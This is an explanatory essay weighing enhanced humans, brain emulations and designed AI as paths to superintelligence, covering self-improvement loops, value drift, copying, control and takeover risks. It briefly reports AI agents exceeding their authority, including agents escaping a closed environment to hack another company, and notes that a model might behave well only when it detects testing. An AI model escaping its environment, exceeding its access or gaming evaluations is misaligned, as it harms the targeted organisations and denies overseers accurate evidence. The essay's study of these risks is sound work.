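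Smarter designers could shorten each round, but only the time spent thinking. If a round of genetic enhancement took five years of design and 20 years of growing up, designers who worked ten times faster would cut it from 25 years to 20.5.

Rounds in computing could shrink much further, because an AI that designs chips can run on the chips it designs. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version of this argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, from an essay now marked obsolete. In it, human-level AIs work for two years and double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doublings would never take more than four years in total, however many there were. The laws of physics would eventually stop them, and chip factories would probably slow them much earlier, because faster designers do not make the factories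 run faster.

Chalmers calls this a speed explosion. He separates it from an intelligence explosion because a mind can become faster without becoming better at thinking.

### Copying and speeding up an emulation

Unlike a living person, an emulation could take part in a speed explosion. Its owners could copy it, pause it or run it on faster hardware, though none of these would improve the mind itself. Copies would not have to grow up, so an extra researcher would be ready as soon as there was a computer to run one.

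Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, as Eth summarises it, describes a period when renting an emulation generally costs less than paying a person for the same work. Market forces rapidly increase the number of emulations, which take over almost all human jobs. Employers choose workers, their training and small mental "tweaks" to maximise profit. Hanson expects most emulations to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today. Much of that difference could come from selection alone, since copying the best engineer a million times raises average ability without making anyone cleverer.

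Such an economy could feed its own growth, because emulated workers could build computers to run more emulated workers, but this would increase the number of workers rather than their intelligence. Eth also points out that Hanson's scenario assumes emulation arrives long before designed AI otherwise would. Emulations would have to become cheap and the economy would have to adjust before any of these new workers built a designed AI.

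Carl Shulman argued in 2010 that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. A copy might accept deletion at the end of a job if others with the same memories and aims carried on. Such groups could coordinate better than strangers. They could also take more risks with self-improvement by testing an edit on one copy and keeping an unedited backup. But copies of one person share the same blind spots, so a thousand of them might be less inventive than a thousand different people.

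The main objection to both scenarios is that early emulations would be few, slow and expensive. Their thinking would cost about 40 times as much as an expert's. If the price of computing halved every two years, they would take about 11 years to become as cheap as experts, and longer to undercut lower-paid workers. Meanwhile, 1 percent of the world's AI chips could run about 20 emulations at five times human speed, which together would do as much thinking as 100 people. That could be enough for a very good laboratory, but the world already has many laboratories of that size.

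Emulations could achieve more if they also improved their own minds. Eth expects this to be much slower than in designed AI, because the brain's messy architecture limits what changes can achieve. But he thinks an emulation would be much easier to modify than a living person.

The mess need not be a major obstacle, because engineers can improve things by trial and error without fully understanding them. If 20 emulations ran at five times human speed and each tested one edit per month of its own time, together they would test 100 edits in a calendar month. If one edit in a hundred helped, they would find an improvement every month, as often as in the software example. But a month might be too short to notice that an edit was slowly making someone anxious or forgetful. If each edit needed a year of observation in the emulation's own time, the group would find only one improvement a year.

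Designed AI is messy too. Training sets the billions of numbers in a language model, and researchers understand only part of what those numbers do. Companies can still improve on a model by changing the training method and training a new one. An emulation has no training method to change, because it copies a brain that genes and decades of experience have already shaped. To grow a better one from the beginning, its makers would have to simulate the brain's development and then a childhood. At five times human speed, twenty years of growing up would take four years.

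Eth is therefore probably right that emulations would improve more slowly than designed AI, but the lack of a training method is a stronger reason to expect this than the brain's messiness. Researchers could test his claim on animals first. Once they had an accurate emulation of a mouse, they could see whether edits made it learn faster without damaging its other abilities.

### How strong the loop is in AI

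AI companies already use AI to improve AI. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and the percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that in an intelligence explosion, the improvements from one cycle have to increase the capacity for further improvement. A rise in AI's share of the work is not enough, because research would go no faster if AI merely replaced researchers one for one.

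Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated how strong the loop would have to be. They define "self-sustaining acceleration" as AI speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power for training. In their model this happens if:

return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

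The return to research compares growth in the efficiency of AI algorithms with growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The effect of algorithms on AI is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so doubling the algorithms' efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The effect of AI on research therefore has to exceed 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

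Nobody has measured this effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. That works out to 9 percent per point, which is less than the 15 percent needed. At 15 percent, they would be more than nine times as productive. The engineers very probably overestimated the benefit, and if so, the loop is even weaker.

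However, 9 percent is an average over all 16 points, and recent models may have helped more than earlier ones. If the engineers' productivity had doubled over the last five points alone, the recent gain would be 15 percent per point, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably increasing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Several bottlenecks could weaken the loop again. Better ideas may be of little use without enough computing power to test them, and experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program runs at 50 percent of the maximum possible efficiency, engineers can make it at most twice as efficient. Progress might therefore come in a burst and then stall once the easy gains run out. AI could also become superb at optimising algorithms without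 gaining much judgment in other fields, so even an explosion in this skill might not produce a superintelligence.

METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3 suggests a stronger effect, although the lower part of that range is consistent with Anthropic's finding of no sustained doubling. Any speed-up from extra spending would not count towards self-sustaining acceleration. A clearer test would be whether progress kept speeding up at a company whose staff and computing power had stopped growing.

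### Building an AI instead of a better brain

An enhanced person could work on AI instead of brains and see results much sooner. In a 40-year career, a scientist could see two rounds of genetic enhancement reach adulthood, compared with 480 monthly rounds of software development.

Bostrom argued in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that enhancement would bring forward the day when machines overtook people, rather than enable people to keep up. In a passage from his book, quoted in Chen's *From HLAI to Superintelligence* (2023), he said that enhanced people might also hasten emulation. Chalmers similarly argued that emulations might find an extendible method of creating intelligence, even though emulation itself is not one.

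In the model used by Cunningham and colleagues, people and AI both improve the algorithms, but only the AI becomes more capable as a result. An enhanced researcher would therefore speed up progress without being part of the feedback loop between the AI and its algorithms.

Enhanced researchers would contribute most if AI lacked "taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Suppose AI cut the routine part of a project from ten weeks to one, but people still needed ten weeks to make the decisions. Enhanced researchers who decided twice as fast would shorten the project from 11 weeks to six. A few dozen such people could make a large difference at a company where human judgment limited the pace of research.

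If an enhanced human started an intelligence explosion, it would be hard to say whether a human or an AI had caused it. For example, an enhanced scientist might discover a training method in 2055 that let an AI improve itself to superintelligence within a year. The scientist would have started the process, but the AI would have done most of the improving. AI might also have designed the gene edits that made the scientist so clever. Implants blur the distinction further, and Chalmers counts a sufficiently intelligent person with a brain implant as an artificial mind.

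A purely human explosion would require people to keep enhancing their descendants for several generations without anyone building a self-improving AI. Chalmers thought that unwillingness or deliberate prevention was the most likely reason an intelligence explosion would not happen, and many enhanced people might refuse to build a self-improving AI. But each generation would be better at building one than the generation before, and a single group could be enough to do it.

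## Would an enhanced human be safer than a designed AI?

A modestly enhanced human would probably be safer than a designed AI of equal ability. The advantage shrinks as the enhancement grows, and scientists know least about the changes that might turn a person into a superintelligence.

The case for the enhanced human is that a person already has acceptable human values, and that these would survive both the enhancement and the power that comes with great intelligence. Nobody can offer a comparable assurance about a designed AI.

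*Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes one of the boldest versions of the safety argument. It claims that minds built like a human brain solve the alignment problem (making an AI's goals match what people intend) and the control problem (keeping a powerful AI in check) "by avoiding them entirely", provided they arrive before AGI. The post covers emulations, people with implants, people with genetically engineered brains, and rough simulations of a generic brain. The claim is weakest for generic simulations, because they aren't copied from a particular person whose values they could inherit. A commenter under *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* similarly calls making many genius humans much safer than making a "supergenius non-social alien".

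Eth gives more detailed reasons for trusting an emulation. Values such as fairness and happiness are extremely hard to specify for a machine, but an emulation has them from the start if the original person did. The brain tolerates small errors, whereas a designed AI might not. Psychologists and psychiatrists also have experience spotting antisocial tendencies in people. Eth thinks an unsafe emulation would be much less dangerous than an unsafe designed AI because it would start near human level and improve slowly, so people could probably stop it in time.

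The last of these reasons doesn't concern values and would apply equally to a designed AI that started near human level and improved slowly. AI has so far improved in steps that people could observe. Eth's other reasons are specific to human minds and depend on who is enhanced and what happens to that person afterwards.

### Yudkowsky's doubts in 2008

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) considered a proposal to scan people into computers and upgrade them slowly before anyone built an AI. He asked whether this was possible before asking whether it was desirable, to avoid growing attached to an option that might not exist. He thought it very unlikely to be possible, because anyone able to scan and improve a brain would have more than enough computing power, and probably enough understanding of the mind, to build an AI. He compared the plan to enlarging a living bird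 to the size of a Boeing 747, which would be harder than building the aircraft.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the upgraded person would be safe. He accepted that a kind human starts with all the moral complexity that an AI's designers would have to supply. But evolution did not build the brain to be modified, and it did not give the brain the wide safety margins that engineers could design into an AI to keep it stable as it improved. He expected the danger of insanity to grow as an enhancement took the brain further from its natural design. An enhanced person with bad intentions would also be a global risk, and his first worry was whether such a person would be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. He did not claim to be confident that AI was the safer choice.

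Yudkowsky has since become much more favourable to enhancement. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen reports that Yudkowsky suggests it as a main way, or even the main way, to avoid an AI that kills everyone, assuming something has delayed AGI for a while. Yudkowsky also discussed the idea in The Trajectory's interview *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*.

The AI side of his comparison is now much weaker. It assumed that engineers would understand their AI well enough to design it to be stable, but companies train today's language models and then try to find out what they have made. His objections to modifying the brain are as strong as they were in 2008.

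### Who would be chosen

Human values alone do not guarantee good conduct, since every tyrant in history had a human brain. How safe an enhanced human would be depends largely on who is enhanced and who chooses them.

Eth expects that the first people emulated will be more ethical than average, because more people would want to emulate someone much more ethical than themselves than someone much less ethical, especially when so much is at stake and the public is debating the choice. He concedes that unethical people might have the means to get themselves emulated anyway.

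The argument works best if the public chooses. But running the first emulation would cost about $350 million a year, so a government, a large company or a billionaire would probably make the decision. The volunteers would also be unusual, because scanning destroys the brain. Most would be dying, or willing to die for the chance of a second life in a computer.

Screening could help, but how much depends on who applies. Suppose one applicant in ten is dangerous, which is not absurd for a position that offers enormous power. If a test caught nine out of ten dangerous applicants and wrongly rejected one in ten of the others, about 1.2 percent of those who passed would be dangerous. If clever applicants could fake their answers and the test caught only half of the dangerous ones, that would rise to 5.8 percent. If the applicants were instead drawn from the general public, of whom perhaps one in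 a hundred is equally dangerous, the first test would leave only 0.1 percent.

Eth thinks that in a market like Robin Hanson's emulation economy, selection for profit would probably outweigh any preference for emulating ethical people. The result need not be bad, since Hanson finds at least weak evidence that most emulations would be more law-abiding and trustworthy than most people today. But an employer wants workers it can trust, and those workers might carry out a harmful plan just as reliably. Competition could also push companies to skip precautions that cost money.

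A government might value loyalty even more than a company would. An army would want enhanced officers who obey orders, and a dictator would want people who would never side with protesters. Neither would have much reason to pick the independent-minded person Eth hopes for.

Genetic enhancement before birth gives the people in charge less control than emulating a hand-picked adult does, and this is a safeguard. Parents can choose an embryo with a high polygenic score for intelligence, but nobody can assess an embryo's morals by interviewing it, as they could an adult's, so nobody can easily select one for obedience to a regime. The child would also grow up with parents, friends and teachers and would form opinions that the people who paid for the procedure might dislike.

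As a precaution, supporters of human enhancement have proposed either enhancing only especially moral people or making enhancement available to many. The second seems more robust. If each person who passes the screening has a 1.2 percent chance of being dangerous, a group of 20 has a 21 percent chance of including at least one dangerous member, but that member would face up to 19 others of similar ability. A single enhanced person is less likely to be dangerous, but if that person is, nobody of equal ability can resist them.

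### Would the values survive the enhancement?

Drugs can change what people want as well as how well they think. Some Parkinson's drugs that imitate dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, make a minority of patients gamble compulsively, which usually stops when doctors reduce the dose. Sedatives and antidepressants also affect memory and emotion. Small genetic differences may matter too. A common variant of the COMT gene changes one building block of an enzyme that breaks down dopamine. Researchers have linked this variant to differences in how people think, although the effects are small and disputed.

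A large gain in intelligence would require much bigger changes than any of these, so it would be surprising if the person's wishes and emotions stayed exactly the same. This unintended change is called value drift, and it could happen even if every step looked like an improvement.

However, a patient who starts gambling usually still loves his children and knows that theft is wrong. Natural variation is also reassuring, because the strongest enhancement usually discussed would add 50 IQ points, and people who already have an IQ of 150 do not have alien values. If an embryo method brought an ordinary couple's child to that level, the child would still be within the existing human range.

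This reassurance applies only within the range of natural human variation. Yudkowsky distinguished between sanely raising an average person to an IQ of 140 and raising a Nobel Prize winner to something beyond human. Only the second would create a mind smarter than anyone now alive, so there are no living examples of what such a mind would care about. The enhancements with the best evidence of safety therefore would not produce a superintelligence.

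The risk also depends on how the person is enhanced. An embryo has no values that could drift, but its unusual brain might develop bad ones during childhood. An adult who receives gene edits or an implant could lose the values they already have. The danger is greatest for an emulation, because its owners could make one change after another without waiting for a child to grow up.

Some people think a person could manage this danger better than an AI company could. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* argues that people can control where their values drift much more than laboratories will be able to with future AIs, because people can observe their own minds from the inside. Eth adds that emulations would presumably avoid edits that would make them someone they did not want to be. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds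 It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that people enhanced a step or two beyond Einstein might begin to see their own flaws accurately.

Introspection is probably better at detecting errors of reasoning than changes in values. A cleverer person can notice a mistake in a proof because the rules of proof have not changed. But someone whose values have changed judges the change by the new values and may approve of it. Drunk drivers often feel fit to drive, and the family of a patient on a dopamine drug may recognize that the patient's gambling is a problem before the patient does.

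Small changes could also add up. Suppose an emulation makes 50 edits to itself, each shifting its values by one unit, which is too little to worry about. If the shifts go in random directions, they partly cancel out, and the emulation will typically end up about seven units from where it started (√50 ≈ 7.1). If they all go in the same direction, it will end up 50 units away. An employer who kept the edits that made the emulation work hardest could easily produce shifts in one direction. Each version might accept the next edit even though the original person would have refused all 50 together.

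A sensible precaution would be to keep an unedited copy of the person's mind and let it judge each new version. This would work as long as the copy could understand the new version. After that, the copy would have to trust explanations from a much cleverer mind, putting it in nearly the same position as people who supervise a designed AI. Slow biological enhancement would at least give families, doctors and governments more time to think about each step.

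### One person copied a thousand times

A person can behave well for decades and still behave badly after gaining great power. Psychologists have studied the effects of power by briefly putting some volunteers in charge of others, or by asking them to recall having power, and then observing how generous or honest they are. In some studies power made people more selfish, while in others it seemed to bring out whatever aims they already had. No experiment has given anyone lasting power over millions of people, so these studies are weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave.

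Political experience is more relevant. Democracies hold regular elections, divide power between institutions and often set term limits. These limits apply even to leaders whom voters chose partly for their good character. They work because a leader needs the cooperation of other people, who can refuse an order, leak a document or resign.

Copying could remove that need. If a respected scientist's emulation ran as a thousand copies, they would share the same aims and so need far less management than a human organisation of that size. Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, compared an emulation with a billionaire who leads badly in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015). Such a billionaire will probably fail to build a successful organisation, however much he spends, but an emulation could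 turn a thousand times the resources directly into a thousand times the capacity.

The thousand copies would also share the scientist's weaknesses. If the scientist could be tempted to cover up a mistake, so could every copy, and there might be no colleague inclined to object. As their experiences diverged, the copies might begin to disagree, which would restore some of the checks found in a normal organisation but could also lead to conflict. Eckersley warned that groups of emulations that feared one another might have reasons to attack first, and that such attacks could escalate unexpectedly.

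Even without violence, competition between copies could change which values dominate. Eckersley described a world in which the most efficient emulations win, leaving "all work and no play". In another, aggressive emulations prevail. In a third, the emulations that try hardest to copy themselves end up owning everything. These outcomes would be bad even if every emulation kept its original values, because the mix of emulations would change.

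At first, a shortage of computing power would prevent all this. If each emulation needs 20,000 H100 chips, a thousand copies would need 20 million, which is half the world's supply if that supply is 40 million. Running them for a year would cost about $350 billion. The scenario becomes realistic only when computing is much cheaper or a single group controls a very large share of it.

Copying is an even greater concern with designed AI than with emulations. The chips needed for one emulation could run roughly 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model, if each copy uses 8 to 16 chips. Living enhanced people cannot be copied, so in this respect they are much safer than either.

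| | Living enhanced person | Emulation | Designed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of values | genes, upbringing and experience | the person scanned | training on human writing and feedback |
| Copies on 20,000 H100s | none | 1 | 1,250 to 2,500 |
| Lifespan | a human lifetime | as long as someone runs it | as long as someone runs it |
| Ways to test it | interviews and past conduct | the same, plus resets and staged situations | resets, staged situations and inspection of its workings |

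### What tests can show about an AI

A designed AI is less alien than it seemed in 2017, when Eth called it a Herculean task to specify values such as fairness in a form a machine could understand. Language models have since learned a great deal about human values from human writing and can usually explain why an action would be unfair, which removes much of the difficulty Eth described.

However, understanding values is different from acting on them. A swindler, for example, has to understand trust very well to exploit it. Companies now have to make sure that a model acts on the values it can describe, even when nobody is watching and another goal conflicts with them.

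AI developers can test how a model responds to temptation in ways that would be impossible or illegal with a person. They can put one model through thousands of staged temptations, resetting its memory after each one. Researchers can also examine the numbers inside the model for signs of what it is doing, although they understand only part of what they find. A candidate for brain enhancement has a past and a reputation, which are valuable evidence, but nobody can rerun that person's life to see what they would have done with more power.

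However, AI agents repeatedly acted outside their authority in 2026. In the most notable case, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, as Joshua Saxe recounts in ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*.

Being able to test an AI freely helps only if the tests resemble the situations it will face and the company acts on bad results. A model that could tell a test from real use could behave well only in the test. Researchers have better evidence about a human's starting point, but they can examine an AI more closely. At ordinary levels of ability, the evidence favours the human, because billions of people have lived alongside one another and most have not tried to seize power. That record is little evidence of how either a human or an AI would behave at superhuman levels.

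An implant that connects a person to an AI may combine the weaknesses of both. A commenter under *Biological superintelligence* compares it to the film *Spider-Man 2*, in which the AI that runs Doctor Octopus's mechanical arms takes control of him. Subtler influence is more likely. If the AI did most of the thinking, it could influence the user's decisions by choosing what to propose and what to leave out, and the user's good values would offer little protection.

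### Extinction or a permanent ruler

The worst outcome usually associated with designed AI is that a misaligned system kills everyone or permanently takes control of the future from humanity. The equivalent fear about an enhanced human is that one person or group rules the world permanently.

Either route could lead to either outcome. An enhanced scientist could build the misaligned AI that kills everyone, by mistake or, as Yudkowsky feared, with bad intentions. An AI that obeyed its owners perfectly could keep them in power. Luisa Rodriguez writes in the introduction to her interview with Daniel Kokotajlo that if there were only a few superintelligent AIs, they would effectively control everything, from robot armies to the information people see. If those AIs were obedient, whoever commanded them would have that control.

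Past dictatorships ended partly because dictators died and because their soldiers and officials sometimes changed sides. A living enhanced ruler would still grow old, at least until medicine could prevent it, and depend on other people. An emulated ruler wouldn't have to age and could staff an army and a civil service with copies. The danger of lasting dictatorship is therefore much greater with emulations, or with people who command obedient AI, than with enhanced people who have neither.

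Which outcome is worse depends on what one values:

- Someone who cares most about the number of good lives in the future will usually think extinction worse. A dictatorship might allow billions of tolerable lives in each generation and might someday reform, whereas extinction ends everything.
- Someone who gives priority to preventing suffering may think lasting rule worse, if the ruler is cruel. An immortal tyrant could make people suffer for thousands of years, and extinction would at least end the suffering.
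- Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will fear extinction more in most cases, since most dictators leave most of their subjects alive.
- Someone who regards self-government as essential to a good life may think permanent rule nearly as bad as extinction, even under a kind ruler.

Loss of control to an AI without extinction is harder to rank. If AIs can have valuable lives, a future that belongs to them might still contain much that is good, but if they have no experiences, it might contain almost nothing of value once people are gone. A human ruler, even a selfish one, would probably want some of the things other humans want, such as friendship and beauty, which is a good reason to prefer an average human ruler to an AI with arbitrary goals. The case for a human ruler is much weaker if the ruler is sadistic, because a sadist has a reason to make people suffer that an indifferent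 AI lacks.

Two people who agree on the probabilities could still prefer different routes if they make these judgments differently. Suppose, using invented figures, that a designed AI had a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, an enhanced human had a 30 percent chance of establishing lasting rule, and there were no other dangers. The enhanced human would be the better choice only if lasting rule were less than a third as bad as extinction. If the chance of lasting rule were 5 percent, the enhanced human would be better unless lasting rule were more than twice as bad as extinction.

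### Eckersley and Sandberg on emulation

Eckersley and Sandberg's *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), the most direct study of the risks of emulation, explores several scenarios and concludes that the risk probably depends on the order in which the necessary research succeeds.

They generally thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because computers would be slower and its effects more gradual. At today's computing prices, running an emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour, so it could change the economy only slowly. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same emulation would cost about $1.20 an hour after 30 years. If the first emulation succeeded then, millions of emulated workers could appear almost at once, before governments had agreed on any rules for them.

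They also suggested, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Many scans would then be available when the first working model appeared, so emulation would begin with a larger population. This is presumably safer because no single person would have a long head start. If understanding came first and scanning were still slow, the first person scanned could make thousands of copies before a second person had one.

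Computer security is central to Eckersley and Sandberg's analysis of brain emulation. An emulation needs computing power to run. If owners can protect their computers, an emulation that wants more copies of itself has to pay for the chips, and the owners can refuse. Eckersley and Sandberg considered emulation comparatively safe under those conditions. If computing power is easy to steal, a hostile emulation could multiply on other people's machines, and countries might attack one another's systems before that happened. *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a forum post about the paper, highlights a disturbing scenario called "The Attacker Always Wins".

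Early emulations would have trouble hiding on stolen machines, since the owner would soon notice 20,000 missing chips. Theft becomes easier as computing gets cheaper, which is another reason early emulation might be safer.

Whether emulation research should be open also depends on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg thought that sharing the technology would make it safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. They tentatively favoured open scientific methods and free software because they saw some reasons to think that good security was possible. Openness would probably also make it harder for one company or government to gain a monopoly. But publication cannot be undone if the judgement about security turns out to be wrong.

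The case for openness looks weaker after a year in which AI agents broke into a company's systems. But AI can also help defenders find and repair faults, so the long-term balance between attack and defence is uncertain. A cautious compromise would be to publish basic science, such as how neurons learn, but not release working models of particular people until the computers that run them have withstood serious attacks.

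### Dangers to the emulations themselves

Another reason not to publish a working emulation is that anyone who obtained the files could do what they liked with the emulated person. They could make any number of copies, force them to work and delete the ones that refused, perhaps without anyone else ever finding out.

Some philosophers object to any research that risks creating such victims. Gizmodo reports that Anders Sandberg cited Thomas Metzinger, who argued in 2003 that developing software that could suffer would be deeply unethical. Sandberg also quoted Jeremy Bentham's view that a being's capacity to suffer is what matters, rather than its ability to reason or talk. Early emulations might be especially likely to suffer, because their makers would be correcting errors in a mind while it was running.

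*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) shows how safety work could itself harm an emulated mind. It imagines a company that creates an emulation called Emma in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To check her values, the company deceives her into thinking she has escaped into the real world and watches what she does. When she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. It trains away unwanted thoughts by repeatedly linking them to stress, anxiety or fear. The company also resets her to a rested state so she never needs sleep, creates copies that exist only long enough to solve one problem, and prepares special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

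Emma is a composite of many people, so she does not inherit one person's character as a strict emulation would. The scenario also gives her about ten million years of experience in just under two years of real time, far more than early hardware could provide. The moral point holds despite both details, because treating a single copy of a real person this way for a month would seriously wrong them.

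Bradley and Saad argue that the same conflict would arise for a designed AI if it merited moral consideration. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such systems until someone resolves the ethical problems, though they do not claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

One of the main arguments for the safety of emulations, that they would be easier to examine than living people, depends on their makers being able to reset, deceive and edit them. If the makers treated an emulation as a person, with a right to refuse such treatment, they would have to rely on the same evidence that people use to judge one another. Otherwise, they would be giving a human mind, with human feelings about captivity and betrayal, good reasons to turn against them.

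The volunteer could agree to the tests before the scan, and every copy would remember agreeing. But participants in medical trials may withdraw at any time. A living enhanced person could do so by walking out of the laboratory, while a copy that changed its mind could leave only if someone else let it.

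## Does brain research bring unsafe AI closer, and does the order of arrival matter?

Even if an emulation would be safer than a designed AI, trying to build one could make a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom gave two reasons in *Superintelligence*. Partial knowledge of the brain might produce brain-inspired AI, which he considered the least safe kind, before anyone finished an emulation. If emulation did come first, designed AI would still follow, so humanity would go through two dangerous transitions instead of one.

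### Learning just enough about the brain

The first reason is spillover, in which progress on one route speeds up another. Neuromorphic, or brain-inspired, AI needs only some general principles from the brain, so programmers could finish it before a brain emulation. Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that before emulation projects produced even a distorted human mind, "they would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI".

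He ranked brain-inspired AI last because it would be messier than designed AI, and so harder to align, and would also lack an emulation's compassion and other human values. He compared building it to copying a classmate's exam answers, because programmers could succeed without understanding what they had made. He preferred a mathematical approach, in which developers could prove theorems about how their system would behave as it became more intelligent.

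Today's designed AI falls far short of that standard. It is closer to the "brute force" path, which Bostrom disliked because it also lets programmers succeed without full understanding. Brain-inspired AI may still be worse, but its disadvantage is smaller than it seemed in 2014.

Eth drew Bostrom's ranking as a curve, with similarity to the human brain on the horizontal axis and expected safety on the vertical axis. As an AI becomes more like a brain, it gets messier, which steadily lowers its safety. Human values raise its safety, but only once the copy is close enough to contain them. Together, the two effects produce a J-shaped curve, with designed AI at a moderate level of safety, brain-inspired AI in the dip, and emulation at the top.

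The curve is a sketch not based on measurements, but it illustrates the worry that a nearly successful emulation with serious errors could slip back into the dip. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, reports a similar concern from Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and two organisations that study catastrophic risks. Tallinn imagined an "uncanny valley" of very capable emulations that aren't quite human, and asked what would happen if an emulation could gain some other advantage by giving up part of its humanity.

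### Two transitions instead of one

Bostrom's second argument assumes that designed AI would eventually be more powerful than any emulation, because the brain's architecture limits what an emulation can become. Someone would therefore probably build designed AI even in a world full of emulations. If designed AI came first and were safe, it could presumably manage emulation when that arrived later, and humanity would have faced only one great risk.

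However, the transition to AI might be less dangerous if emulation came first. *Superintelligence 27*, another summary from the reading group on Bostrom's book, lists his reasons. Emulations would already be numerous and fast, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them. People can probably control an AI more easily if their own minds are not too far behind it. The group that developed emulation first might also be far ahead of its rivals when it built AI.

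Bostrom thought emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but he found its effect on total risk unclear once he included a second transition. In his view, promoting emulation makes more sense for people who doubt that ordinary humans can solve the control problem, and for people who expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time.

Eth is more confident that emulation should come first, because emulated researchers could then build the designed AI. He hopes they would be copies of particularly intelligent and ethical people. They could also help teach an AI human values. One way is to let the AI watch people and learn from their feedback, and people who think faster can give more feedback. If a team like this could not make designed AI safe, ordinary researchers would be even less likely to manage it. But Eth accepts that the emulation economy Robin Hanson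 describes would be much more competitive than today's, which could make the race to build designed AI closer.

Salamon made a similar case in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman. She described emulation as an unstable stage, because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster. The world would then move to one of four lasting outcomes: a controlled intelligence explosion, an uncontrolled one, totalitarian rule or extinction. She thought passing through emulation would probably improve the chance of a good outcome.

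Her main reason was that emulated researchers would have more time to work on safety. The United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If a project had the same lead in emulation and ran its researchers at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 years of their own time before a rival caught up. Faster chips would speed up the emulations as well as the AI programs they were studying, so the programs would not become harder for the emulations to follow.

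Early emulations would gain far less. At five times human speed, a four-year lead would give them 20 years of subjective time, and a shortage of chips would keep their number small. Salamon's argument therefore depends on emulations that are much cheaper and faster than the first ones would be, and rivals might catch up before such emulations existed.

### When would a push for emulation help?

A simple calculation can combine Bostrom's two arguments with the replies. The figures are invented, and "risk" means the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose the risk is 30 percent if designed AI comes first and 50 percent if brain-inspired AI does. If emulation comes first, suppose its arrival carries a 5 percent risk, and the later arrival of designed AI carries a 20 percent risk because emulated researchers help to make it safe. The total for the emulation path is:

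1 − (0.95 × 0.80) = 0.24

Emulation first is therefore better than designed AI first, at 24 percent against 30. But people who push for emulation may get brain-inspired AI instead. If q is the chance of that, the push reduces the risk only when:

0.24 × (1 − q) + 0.50 × q < 0.30

This works out to q < 0.06 ÷ 0.26, or about 23 percent. If a larger share of successful pushes produced brain-inspired AI, it would be better not to try to change the order of arrival.

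The result depends heavily on how much the emulated researchers help. The only number that varies in the next table is the risk from designed AI when it arrives after emulation.

| Risk when designed AI follows emulation | Total risk if emulation comes first | The push helps if the chance of brain-inspired AI is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 44% |
| 20% | 24% | 23% |
| 25% | 28.8% | 6% |
| 30% | 33.5% | no value is low enough |

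In the last row, emulated researchers make designed AI no safer than ordinary researchers would, so emulation only adds its own 5 percent risk. This is Bostrom's second argument in its simplest form. Developing emulation first reduces the total risk only if the emulated researchers lower the later risk from designed AI from 30 percent to about 26 percent or less.

The calculation covers only cases where the push changes what comes first. In most cases designed AI would probably still come first, and the push might speed it up. Suppose the push changed the order in 1 percent of cases, and one in ten of those produced brain-inspired AI. The risk in those cases would fall from 30 to 26.6 percent, lowering the overall risk by 0.034 percentage points. If spillover raised the risk from designed AI to 30.1 percent in the other 99 percent of cases, that would add 0.099 points to the overall risk,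 nearly three times as much. A little help to ordinary AI research could therefore matter more than the danger of brain-inspired AI.

### Can a project copy a brain without understanding it?

Spillover would be small if researchers could copy a brain without learning why it is intelligent. Anders Sandberg and Randal Koene discussed this possibility at a 2019 workshop held by the Carboncopies Foundation, an organisation devoted to emulation that Koene founded. According to Wiley, they concluded that emulation research might not help AI much. An emulation team needs to know how individual neurons work and how to reproduce them, but it may not need to know what the whole network computes.

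*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 essay, argues that no real project could work like this. Its author agrees that a finished emulation would be valuable, because it would start with human values and might protect humanity from unsafe AI, but objects to the partial results that must come first. These include any model or method that reproduces part of what makes human brains powerful, even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron.

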